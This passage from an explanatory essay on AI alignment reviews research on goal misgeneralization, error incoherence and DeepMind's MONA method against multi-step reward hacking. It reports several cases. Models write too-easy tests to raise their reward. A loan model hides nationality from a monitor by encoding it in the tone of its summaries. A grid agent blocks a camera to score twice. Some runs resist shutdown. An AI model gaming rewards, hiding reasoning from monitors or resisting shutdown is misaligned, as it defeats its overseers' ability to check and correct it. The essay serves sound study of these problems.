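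The essay also claims that training actively selects against good values, while almost any training task improves general ability. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn something useful. But a model with humanlike empathy might waste effort wondering whether it should be solving ten million calculus problems, and lose out to one that just solved them. This example isn't convincing if alignment means pursuing what the designers intended, because they intended the model to solve the problems. A better example from the essay is raters who reward agreeableness more than sincerity, because the training then favours a model its designers don't want.

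### Agents with the right skills and the wrong goal

The best-known experiment on this kind of failure used the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still reached the end of the level competently, but generally ignored the coin.

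Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level has kept its skills but is pursuing something else. The two can be hard to tell apart from scores alone. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, that got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

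More frequent feedback of the same kind would not have helped. The reward was accurate in every training level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same as one that headed for the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

By a rough calculation, that correction was slight. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident about 55% of the time, it misses 45% of the randomly placed coins. With random coins in 2% of levels, it loses only 0.9% of its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with the training coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. A few corrections that distinguish the two goals can therefore help more than any number that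 fit both equally well.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location had become unreliable.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to treat keys as an end rather than a means, as people also say humans do with food.

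These agents were small networks that learned only from game images and rewards. They had no background knowledge of coins or what a designer might want with one, whereas a language model could probably infer the designer's aim. These results are therefore compatible with Millidge's argument, but they refute any general claim that a system that keeps its abilities in a new setting will also keep the intended goal.

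*CoinRun* also reports that learning without correction does not always make goals drift. A second agent, ACE, kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards there and ended up with the intended goal. Its developers designed it for this purpose, so the result shows that such learning can improve a goal, but not that it usually does.

### Consistent errors and random ones

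A system left alone with a long task could go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by making mistakes that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by asking models the same questions many times. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose one taxi driver always stops 3 km north of the station, and another stops 3 km north half the time and 3 km south the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first driver's error is all bias because every trip ends in the same wrong place, while the second driver's is all variance because the stops average out at the station. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance's share of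 the total error, so it is 0 for the first driver and 1 for the second.

The experiments usually used at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tests included science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

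Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The group with more reasoning was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it let them catch more of their mistakes.

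A steadily wrong goal would probably produce the opposite pattern. Suppose that on each street a driver makes an independent random error of about 100 metres and also drifts 10 metres north. The random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of streets, while the total drift grows in proportion to the number of streets.

| Streets driven | Total drift | Typical random error | Random share of squared error |
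|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 100 m | 99% |
| 100 | 1 km | 1 km | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 km | 10 km | 1% |

If a system drifts steadily in one direction, its errors look less random as tasks get longer. Hägele and colleagues found that errors looked more random on longer tasks, which is some evidence that these models weren't building up a consistent error over the tasks in the study. It is weaker evidence about much longer tasks, where a drift too small to notice at first could eventually outweigh the random errors.

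The more capable models weren't reliably more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or somewhat less coherent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, which fits Millidge's view that objectives are the easier part.

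However, these tasks all had a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because a better learner gets closer to the mistaken objective. The models that trained on their own majority vote behaved this way. They ended up giving the same stock answer to nearly everything, so their error-incoherence score would have been near 0.

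Random errors can also do serious harm. If a model resists shutdown in one run out of 30, and people shut down 3,000 copies a day, about 100 will resist each day. Averaging many answers reduces randomness, and with o4-mini the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging works badly for actions in the world, because nobody can rerun an irreversible action and average the results.

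### When later rewards shape earlier actions

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of feedback on alignment. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a defence against multi-step reward hacking, in which a system needs at least two steps together to get the high reward.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first score depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The second depended mainly on how many tests the program passed. Some made-up scores show the temptation:

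| Tests the model writes | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages whatever raises the total score, so it favours the easy tests. MONA trains each step only on its own score. Writing easy tests then scores 0.9, the same as writing thorough ones, so the model gains nothing by making the next step easier. To encourage planning, an overseer can add approval to a step's score for actions that look useful for later steps. The overseer has to base that approval on the plan itself, before seeing how it turns out.

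Both versions received the same supervision. The model with ordinary training learned to write tests that were too easy and earned more reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. Each version ran ten times with different random seeds.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, although it hardly ever triggered the monitor. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described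 the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

Penalising a model for visible bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning instead of giving it up. In this case, though, the penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded the information covertly. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

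These results fit if slack means the gap between an action and the last reward that can influence it, because MONA shortens that gap. They conflict if slack means a lack of feedback. MONA gives the first step less feedback, since the program's score no longer affects how the model writes tests. An extra signal from later in the task made alignment worse because the model had found a way to control it.

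The source of the feedback also matters. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. Reward hacking returned even though the training was still short-sighted. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy responded to that tone.

A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box there. The agent could score twice by pushing another box in front of the camera. Agents that looked only one step ahead never learned this trick, and it became more likely as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, some horizons produced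 the intended behaviour without the trick.

MONA gives up some good plans so that the system learns only what its overseers can follow. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would hardly have approved of that move, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it. The example also counts against Millidge's claim that judging is easier than achieving, at least when a person is judging a plan from a more skilled system.

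The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, which they think developers can monitor in other ways. Their experiments had artificial features. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training would have something to improve.

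### Hallgren's experiment

In *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, Hallgren suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then measuring how well each agent's alignment carries over to a new situation. He leaves the details open, and the result would be hard to interpret without careful controls.

Suppose the agents drive taxis on ten-street trips, and an inspector marks each street as good or bad. If one agent gets all ten marks and the other gets a single mark per trip, the second might behave worse just because it received a tenth of the feedback. Giving it ten times as many trips would equalise the number of marks, but would also give it ten times the driving experience. Three agents would separate the possible causes better:

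- The first gets each mark as soon as it finishes the street.
- The second gets the same ten marks together at the end of the trip.
- The third gets only the number of good streets.

Any difference between the first two agents would come from delay, because they receive identical information. The comparison works only if the first agent can use its marks during the trip, by reading them or by updating its weights. Many training methods update the weights only after a whole attempt, so if the agents also couldn't read their marks, both would learn the same things.

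The second and third agents receive feedback at the same time but in different amounts. The second agent's ten good-or-bad marks can carry up to ten bits, while the third agent's count from 0 to 10 can carry at most about 3.5, so the third agent would need nearly three times as many trips to receive as much information. Researchers can't equalise both information and experience at once, but they could run one comparison with equal information and another with equal numbers of trips. If the third agent's alignment were worse in both, neither the amount of feedback nor the amount of practice would be a likely explanation.

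The agents also need to be equally capable. Researchers could stop training each one when it handles 90% of ordinary trips well, and check that all three can still find their way around the new town. An agent that gets lost there can't carry out a bad plan, and might look better aligned than a skilled agent with the same goal. As in CoinRun, the researchers should count failures of skill separately from competent trips to the wrong place.

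The training trips must also leave the goal equally ambiguous for each agent. Suppose the shortest route always pleases the passenger during training, but not in the new town. If only the first agent also trained on a few trips where the shortest route didn't please the passenger, it would probably do better in the new town, just as a few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun. The improvement would then come from the variety of its training trips rather than from how often it was corrected.

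Hallgren originally suggested that less slack might narrow the gap between alignment and capabilities. If so, the first agent should do best. The discussion under sudo's question about slack suggests a rival prediction, that more optimisation will make a wrong goal more coherent. A reply there describes an experiment in which optimising a stand-in for the true reward first improved the true result and then made it worse. Frequent feedback might only make an agent reach that decline sooner, so researchers should test the agents at several points in training, not just at the end.

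Existing studies each supply part of the design:

| Study | What the researchers compared | What stayed the same | Test in a changed situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Different shares of training levels with random coins | The game and the reward | Yes |
| Hägele and colleagues | Longer and shorter reasoning on the same question | The model and the question | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Training with and without later rewards affecting earlier steps | The model and the supervision | Only to check whether decisions depended on nationality |

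Farquhar and colleagues come nearest to testing this, because they controlled the supervision closely. A better test would train both versions of the model on problems where easy and thorough tests earn the same total reward, then change the problems so that easy tests earn more. This would show whether a model that had never learned the hack would start using it once there was an incentive to.

Hallgren's proposal varies the feedback only during training, whereas Ev's long absence began after she had finished testing her design. A second stage could test absences after training. The taxi agents would keep learning in the new town and store notes on what they discovered, and the inspector would return after 10 trips for some copies and after 1,000 for others. Each time, the inspector would measure how well the agent drove and how often it served the passenger. If agents left alone for longer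 drove better but served the passenger less often, they would show a small version of what Soares predicts. If service held steady through 1,000 trips of new discoveries, that would support Millidge.
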